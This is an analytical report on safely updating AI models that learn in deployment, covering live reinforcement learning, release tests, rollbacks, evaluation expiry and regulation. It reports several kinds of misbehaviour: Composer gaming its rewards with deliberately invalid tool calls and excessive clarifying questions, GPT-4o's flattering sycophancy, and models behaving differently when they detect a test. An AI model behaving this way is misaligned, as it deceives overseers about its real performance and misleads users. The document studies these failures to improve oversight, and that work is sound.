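Cursor ran a much faster version of this process for its coding model Composer, with a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. In the cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe, the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and uses them to update all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if there is no significant regression. The short cycle keeps training close to on-policy, because the interactions come from the checkpoint being trained or a very recent one.

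CursorBench uses tasks from the work of Cursor's engineers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, and its description is only 390 characters long. Separate tests cover ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions that the model should answer without editing anything. Cursor runs them on a fixed copy of the live product, so that any change in score comes from the model. Neither account gives the tests that a five-hourly update had to pass, or the size of the drop in score that counted as significant.

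Even a faithful copy of the product has limits. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, says that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and behaves differently in it. A trial with real users avoids that problem. Cursor tested Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results:

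| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are the company's figures for its own product. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the trial, the margins of error or the starting rates. They also don't identify the version Composer was compared with or report any safety results. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so they are weak evidence of improvement in anything else. Shorter waits may also have pleased users even if the code was no better.

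A trial needs a lot of traffic to detect changes this small. Suppose 80% of edits stayed in the codebase before the update, and the 2.28% is a relative rise, to about 81.8%. Each group would need about 7,300 edits for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% false-alarm rate. At 50 tickets a day and one edit per ticket, the coding company would need more than a working year. If it split one month's 1,000 tickets evenly between the groups, it could reliably detect only a change of about 7 points. It could still use short trials to catch serious faults, and compare the model after a month of updates with the checkpoint from the start of that month.

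### How Composer gamed its rewards

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures weren't penalized.

For example, suppose a task has a 20% chance of success, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. A proper attempt gets an average reward of −0.6, while an attempt with a broken call is discarded and has no effect on training. Training therefore makes proper attempts at such tasks less likely but does nothing to discourage broken calls. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem, although counting invalid calls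 per task might have revealed it.

The second exploit was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer got no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Clarifying questions are often useful, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask more of them never levelled off. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling steeply, and changed the reward to stabilise it. A test for over-eager editing would not have caught this, because a model that never edited anything would do very well on it.

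Cursor had earlier used a similar incentive on purpose. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

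$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Tab therefore learns to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. Autocomplete can reasonably make no suggestion, but an agent is supposed to do the task it has been given.

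A trial can also look better because the agent avoids risky edits. Suppose the coding agent edits code on all 100 requests, and the engineers keep 80 of the edits. After an update, it asks questions instead on the 20 riskiest requests, where the engineers would have kept 8 edits. They now keep 72 of 80 edits, so the rate rises from 80% to 90% even though they keep fewer edits. The company should also measure the share of all requests that lead to a kept edit, which falls from 80% to 72%.

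Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users notice when they don't get what they want. This is plausible for a missing edit, but much less plausible for a hidden bug or a wrong answer that pleases the user.

The product has changed considerably since then. Cursor removed its documentation for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 in July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). SpaceX bought Cursor in August, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), and renamed it Grok Build at the end of November. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes that model, trained jointly with SpaceXAI, as the company's most capable.

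Live testing continued after the move away from those versions. In *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, O'Keefe and Volkov describe a program that picks a model for each request. They tested it first on logged traffic kept out of training, then on live users. They counted a user moving on to the next task as a strong positive sign and a user correcting the agent as a strong negative one, so an engineer who moved on without noticing a bug would look satisfied. Neither the router's description nor the Grok 4.7 page mentions updates every five hours, so the company may have stopped making them.

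### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

A faulty update can pass both offline tests and a live trial, as an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o did in 2025. OpenAI began releasing it in ChatGPT on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

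OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of two post-mortems, describes the checks before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

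OpenAI also runs safety tests before its live trials, but the tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A model that flatters ordinary users could easily pass them. OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process.

The expert testers gave the only warning, and it was imprecise. Some worried more about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results from users. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

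The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial had the same weakness because it compared versions using ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the product. If users reward flattery, a trial that measures their approval will make a flattering model look like an improvement. The company also needs some measures that play no part in training, such as an independent check of whether the answers were right.

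OpenAI initially assessed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, had together weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. Its shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account gives the size of the trial or measures each change's contribution, so the explanation is plausible but hard to verify.

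Afterwards, OpenAI promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try an update early
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training
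- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

These changes suit a company that releases an update every few months. OpenAI, for example, had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. But experts can't spend long with a model that changes every five hours, or even every night. The coding company could have two experienced engineers examine one checkpoint a week and compare it with January's, and could give them the power to stop releases while the company investigates.

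### Small losses that add up

A series of updates can do serious damage even if each one passes the release test. Suppose the test allows a checkpoint to score up to 1 point below the previous one, and each update lowers the score by 0.3 points. Every update passes, but after twenty the agent has lost 6 points. This would take just over four days with an update every five hours, or four working weeks for the nightly coding agent.

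The company can prevent this by also comparing each new checkpoint with its anchor checkpoint from January. The losses are then 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 points, so the fourth update fails. The company should keep the comparison with the previous checkpoint to catch sudden drops. If the agent has gained 5 points since January and then loses 3 overnight, it is still ahead of the anchor, but something has clearly gone wrong.

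Real scores are noisy, which complicates both comparisons. If the test has 1,000 items and a tenth of them change between pass and fail, the measured difference has a standard error of about 1 point. Compared with the previous checkpoint, an update that lowers the true score by 0.3 points will appear to lower it by more than 1 point about 24% of the time. An update that leaves the true score unchanged will appear to do so 16% of the time. The test would block some of the harmful updates by luck, but each one that passed would still lower the true score by 0.3 points.

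The real loss relative to the anchor grows with each update. After ten updates it is 3 points, and if the standard error is still 1 point, the test will raise an alarm about 98% of the time.

A five-hour cycle means about 34 release tests a week, so false alarms are a bigger problem than with nightly tests. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent results, the chance of at least one false alarm in a week is 83%, even on a single measure. Requiring a second failure on fresh items cuts the rate to 0.25% per update, or about one false alarm every 12 weeks, but the company will miss more real losses. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real loss, both tests will detect it only 64% of the time.

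However, comparisons with the same anchor aren't fully independent of each other. If the anchor happened to score 1 point too high when the company tested it, every later checkpoint will look 1 point worse than it is. Retesting the anchor, including on new items, reduces this error.

A release test should also not reward the company for testing too little. If it blocks a checkpoint only when there is clear evidence of harm, a test with ten items will let almost everything through. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that any loss is acceptably small. Suppose the company will accept a true loss of up to 2 points from the anchor, and wants at most a 5% chance of releasing a checkpoint that is worse than that. With a standard error $s$, the measured change must be better than

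$$-2 + 1.64s$$

With 1,000 items, the standard error is 1 point and the cut-off is −0.36 points, so an equally good checkpoint would fail 36% of the time. With 4,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and the cut-off to −1.18 points, and an equally good checkpoint would fail about 1% of the time.

Replacing the anchor too often lets small losses add up. If the company makes the latest checkpoint its anchor every month and allows a 1-point loss each time, the agent can lose 12 points in a year. Keeping January's checkpoint as a second, permanent anchor would limit the total loss.

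### Users kept on an old model

The company can measure how months of updates affect the people who use the agent by keeping a random group of engineers on January's checkpoint until June. A trial of a few days is too short to show this. Unlike a frozen twin, the old model in this group gets replies, corrections and follow-up requests. The company can compare this group with engineers who use the updated agent, looking at how many bugs reach customers, how carefully engineers review patches, and which jobs they still give the agent. The group is far too small to measure rare harms, which requires thousands of prompts written to test safety.

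As with a frozen twin, the comparison can understate the gain from updates when both models work on the same code. Suppose the agent would pass 58% of tickets if nobody had received any updates, and 67% if everybody had. If tests that the updated agent adds to the code raise the old model's pass rate to 61%, the company measures a gain of 6 points instead of 9. If the updated agent adds confusing code instead, the old model also does worse, and the comparison understates the harm.

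Assigning whole teams with separate repositories reduces this mixing, but makes the result less precise. Tickets from one team tend to have similar outcomes, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated tickets. If there are $n$ tickets in total, $m$ per team, and a share $\rho$ of the variation comes from differences between teams, the number of independent tickets that would be equally informative is about

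$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 1,000 tickets from ten teams and $\rho = 0.05$, this is only 168.

Engineers also change what they ask for. Suppose each group has 60 easy tickets and 40 hard ones. The old model passes 90% of the easy tickets and 30% of the hard ones, and the updated agent passes 95% and 50%. If engineers give both models every ticket, the pass rates are 66% and 77%. But if engineers using the old model learn to do the hard tickets themselves, its pass rate rises to 90% and it appears to be the better agent, even though it completes only 54 of its group's 100 tickets and the updated agent completes 77. The company should count every ticket that each group receives, including those that never reach the agent.

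Engineers who know they have the old model may also lose interest in it, or copy working methods from colleagues who have the new one. In June, the company could move half of the held-back teams to the current checkpoint. Suppose the checkpoint passes 62% of their tickets in the first week, and 67% for teams that had the updates all along. The updated teams may have had more practice with the agent, the agent may have learned their code and preferences from their sessions, or both. If the gap closes over the following weeks while the weights stay fixed, practice is the more likely explanation.

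Keeping people on an old model has drawbacks, and the company can't justify leaving them with a known security fault. If it has to fix the old model during the test, it should record the date and analyse the periods before and after the fix separately.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

To roll back a learning agent, a company has to stop new releases before restoring the old weights, or the next update may replace them. OpenAI's full rollback took about 24 hours, enough time to release four more checkpoints on Composer's schedule.

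A company that rolls back an update also has to choose which checkpoint to restore. An earlier checkpoint may have the same fault in a less visible form. Once the company knows what the fault is, it can write a test for it and run it on its saved checkpoints until it finds one without the fault. It should then repeat the ordinary release test, because an old checkpoint may not work with tools or instructions that have changed since it was saved.

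The sessions from the faulty period are still in the logs. If the agent learned to flatter engineers, those sessions contain flattering answers with good ratings, and training on them could bring the fault back. Before restarting the nightly job, the company should remove the affected sessions or grade them again, and correct the reward. It should also restore the running averages and other training state saved with the old checkpoint, and check any notes that the faulty agent wrote for later sessions.

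## Deciding when a past evaluation no longer applies

The coding company can run a release test every night, but some evaluations take too long to run that often. Suppose in January it paid outside security experts to spend three weeks trying to get the agent to write malware, and they failed. By June the agent has gone through more than a hundred updates. The company has to decide whether the January finding still holds, and what should make it hire the experts again.

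### The argument that evaluations expire

In a January 2026 essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative starts from the point that evaluators usually assume the model they test is the model people use. A test report applies until the next version if the weights stay frozen, but if the model learns during use, the report gradually stops matching it, which the Initiative compares to a half-life.

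Its example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then changes over six months. It picks up exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It also refuses less often, because users who push back on a refusal usually turn out to be legitimate and training rewards satisfying them. It may also learn to recognise formal tests and behave more carefully in them. Nobody attacks CodeBot or intends these changes. Constant retesting doesn't fully solve the problem, because the tests can end up in the training data.

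The essay makes four proposals:

- drift limits, which keep the deployed model within a measurable distance of the one evaluators tested, and trigger a new evaluation if it goes further
- detailed logs of what the model learned in use
- separate components, some stable and responsible for safe behaviour, others free to learn
- continuous certification, in which regulators monitor the model throughout its use

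None of these ideas is fully developed, according to the essay. Logs are the most practical, because a company that wants to rebuild its checkpoints needs them anyway. Separation looks much harder, because even a small adapter on top of frozen weights can override a refusal. Certification would have to keep up with frequent releases. An update every five hours produces about 1,750 checkpoints a year, so a regulator could realistically approve only the testing procedure and then monitor the results.

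The essay also treats versions as having no natural boundary, because CodeBot changes with every interaction. But the nightly agent and Composer change only from one checkpoint to the next. January's evaluation is still correct about January's checkpoint, though it is weaker evidence about June's, and some findings lose their value as evidence much faster than others.

### Which findings an update undermines

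| January finding | What could undermine it |
|---|---|
| The agent refuses to write malware | Almost any training, including on harmless sessions |
| It can't write a working exploit | Training on security work, better general coding, new tools |
| It doesn't reveal memorised passwords | Any new session that contains a password |
| It passes 62% of tickets | New weights, or different tickets with the same weights |
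| The sandbox blocks outside network access | A change to the sandbox, but not to the weights |

The finding about refusals is the most likely to become outdated. Findings that the agent lacks an ability should last longer if the training data is unrelated to that ability, but general improvement at programming could still invalidate them. Protections outside the model, such as the sandbox, don't depend on the weights, though a more capable agent might find a hole that the January agent missed.

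A finding that an agent is dangerous should also stand for longer than a finding that it is safe. If the January agent could write an exploit and the June agent fails a quick test, the ability may still be there and easy to recover, as the facts were in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. The company should assume the agent still has the ability until a thorough test shows otherwise.

### Whether small changes can be bounded

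A drift limit would be most useful if it guaranteed something about behaviour. KL divergence does give a guarantee of this kind. For any type of answer, such as a harmful one, the rate can change by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}}$$

where KL compares the two checkpoints' whole answers on the same prompts. Suppose the January agent complies with 0.5% of harmful prompts and the company wants to guarantee that June's stays below 1%. The rate may then rise by 0.005, so KL must be no more than $2 \times 0.005^2$, or 0.00005. The reinforcement-learning update in the earlier example with two bug fixes had a KL of 0.58, over 10,000 times as much. The guarantee is mathematically sound but far too loose for rare failures.

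A limit on ratios suits rare failures better. If no harmful answer becomes more than twice as likely as it was in January, the failure rate can't go above 1%. But the limit has to refer to January's checkpoint. If each update can make an answer 1% more likely than the night before, then after 250 nights the failure rate could reach

$$0.5\% \times 1.01^{250} \approx 6\%$$

The company couldn't apply a ratio limit to ordinary tickets without preventing the agent from learning, because an agent that learns to fix a new kind of bug has to make the right fix many times more likely. It could apply one to harmful prompts, but to confirm that the limit held, it would have to check every possible answer to every possible harmful prompt, and in practice it can only sample them. Drift limits are therefore more useful as a warning that an old evaluation may no longer apply than as proof that it still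 does.

### Triggers for a new evaluation

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Every three months | Sudden damage soon after a test |
| Number of updates | Every 60 updates | One update that does as much harm as 60 |
| Training compute | Four times the original total | Cheap updates with large effects |
| Distance in outputs from the anchor | KL above a set limit | Changes on prompts outside the sample |
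| Change on a probe set | A move of 2 points | Skills and harms that the set doesn't cover |
| Change in internal features | Weaker refusal directions | Harms with no known internal sign |

Limits based on elapsed time or the number of updates are easy to apply and hard to game. But in Kongsilp's simulated shop, three of five agents collapsed after a single night's training. If a company runs its full evaluation every 13 weeks and a harmful update is equally likely on any night, the fault will be six and a half weeks old on average at the next evaluation. If each evaluation has an 80% chance of catching the fault, detection will take nearly ten weeks on average.

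Training compute is a reasonable trigger for re-evaluation when a developer trains a new model, but a poor one when an agent makes small updates. Suppose the agent's model has 100 billion weights and took $10^{25}$ operations to train. At roughly six operations per weight per token, training on 50 tickets of 100,000 tokens each adds $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations a night. The agent would need about 40,000 years of working nights to reach four times the original total. Several attempts per ticket would shorten this, but it would still take thousands of years.

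Output distance reflects what the agent does, but it can also raise false alarms, for instance when the agent adopts a new code layout. Chen and colleagues found a large KL divergence with almost no forgetting in one model, so the company needs to calibrate the limit on updates whose effects it has measured. It also needs to measure the distance on harmful prompts, since the agent could answer those differently while still writing the same patches as in January.

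The Oxford essay sees monitoring internal features as the most promising approach. It argues that if researchers knew the 50 features that implement refusal, the company could check those after every batch instead of sampling from an unlimited set of prompts, and might see them decay before behaviour changed. The essay acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet, because current methods describe a fixed model and not how its features change. Any list of features would also become outdated, since refusal directions can rotate during training.

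A trigger for re-evaluation should respond to gains as well as losses. A release test normally blocks a checkpoint that performs worse, so an agent that improves by 8 points at finding security flaws would pass, even though that improvement could undermine the January finding that it can't write an exploit.

I expect the coding company would do best to repeat its evaluation by a fixed date, and sooner whenever scores on a probe set rise or fall or somebody changes the reward, the tools or the source of training data.

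### Planned changes to medical devices

Medical regulators have already had to decide when an update needs a new review. In the United States, a maker normally needs fresh authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 lets the maker get a set of future changes authorised in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the US Food and Drug Administration wants in a plan for AI devices:

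- a description of each planned change, including whether software will make it automatically and whether every device gets the same version
- the method for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks set beforehand
- an assessment of the risks of each change and of all the changes together

The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA (2025) has since reissued it under the same title.

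One of its invented examples is software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, within a fixed margin of the original device's. If a retrained version meets both conditions, the maker can release it without another application. In a second scenario, the retrained version can also predict instability before it starts. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new authorisation to market the device for prediction, even though its results on the original measures are no worse.

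The guidance recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, as the coding company's release test does. Similarly, if a competitor seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one, the law requires it to compare its device with the version from before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the modified version. If an update fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and not implement the update.

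This system suits narrow products better than a general agent. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, while a night of coding sessions could change almost anything about an agent. The system also has little history with devices that learn by themselves. The guidance allows plans for automatic updates and suggests setting boundaries for them, but in late 2024 an official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive.

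### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include some used in medical devices, education and hiring. A coding agent would not normally count as high-risk. But if a company adapted its agent to rank job applicants and retrained it on recruiters' decisions, the agent would need a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

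A substantial modification requires a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) cites Article 3(23), which defines such a modification as a change after release that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, says changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must also have assessed them in advance.

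The hiring agent's provider might therefore plan to retrain it every month on the latest year of applications, and to reject any update that lowers accuracy for any demographic group by more than 2 points. An update within those limits should fall under the exception, but adding an analysis of video interviews would not.

It's less clear how precise the plan has to be. CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, treats routine retraining that slightly shifts performance between groups as a grey area, and notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan, but providers of hiring systems carry out the first assessment themselves, with no outside body involved, so a vague plan could excuse a lot of drift.

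A planned update can also undermine the evaluation of another system. In one of CERRE's examples, a routine update makes a hospital program's surgical risk scores more accurate for elderly patients. A second program, which uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds, then performs worse although nobody has changed it. The coding company would have the same problem if an automatic reviewer had tuned its checks to the January agent's patches.

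Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. Providers must also take measures against any such feedback loops. If the hiring agent wrongly ranks one group low, recruiters hire few people from it, and the agent gets little evidence that it was wrong. A test on past applicants could easily miss this, because it uses the same recruiters' decisions as the correct answers.

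Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to COBALT. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It does not change the exception in Article 43(4). The postponement does not list the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but assessors have little to check until the requirements apply.

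Most high-risk systems already on the market by those dates come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. An older system that keeps learning might therefore not have to comply if a year of nightly training counts as changing only its weights, not its design.

### The AI companies' own rules

The largest AI companies publish frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Past versions used several of the triggers above. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's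 April 2025 framework covered new frontier models, significant changes in how an existing model was deployed, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability.

The companies revise these documents often, so their current rules may differ. Under the 2024 rules, a single nightly update would almost never have triggered a test, but a long series of them probably would have because of the time limits. OpenAI's wording is harder to apply to small updates, because the company can't know whether an update brought an unexpected gain without testing for one. Switching on persistent learning might have counted as a significant change in deployment, but that would have triggered one evaluation at the start and none of what the model learned afterwards.

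These triggers mostly concern new abilities. A model could stop refusing harmful requests without becoming more capable or crossing any of the compute thresholds, so the company would need separate triggers for the loss of safe behaviour.

### Keeping the weights frozen

An operator can avoid much of this by never updating the weights. *Learning on the Job*, a July 2026 paper, argues that each weight update adds training costs, risks forgetting and requires new evaluation and safety testing, which many organisations can't afford. It proposes storing lessons as written rules that a frozen model looks up when needed.

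The paper tests this on 97 simulated banking requests, with four attempts at each. Every agent could search the bank's policy documents. After a failure, some also received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time.

| Success rate over all attempts (%) | No memory | Memory with corrections | Other model's finished memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 17.0 | 28.9 |
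| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | 39.7 | 31.4 |

These gains are large, but the agents received the same requests again and each condition ran only once. The authors work for the company that makes the memory system.

The last column is also evidence that an evaluation can stop being valid even when the weights are frozen. Mistral Large's success rate more than quadrupled once it could read Claude's rules, with no change to its weights. Testing the model without those rules would have badly underestimated what the agent could do. Memory can also weaken safe behaviour, as it did in Shao and colleagues' coding agent.

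Stored rules can also misfire on a request that only looks similar. With corrections, Mistral Large failed all four attempts at each of 3 requests, out of the 13 it had solved at least once without memory. The paper attributes losses of this size to chance, which is plausible with so few requests, but it acknowledges that rules sometimes misfire.

Frozen weights still make the problem easier, because a person can read a new rule before the agent uses it, and the company can empty the memory to get back exactly the system it evaluated in January. But while the agent uses its memory, an evaluation applies to one set of weights and one saved copy of the memory, so the company needs to define which changes to either should trigger a retest.
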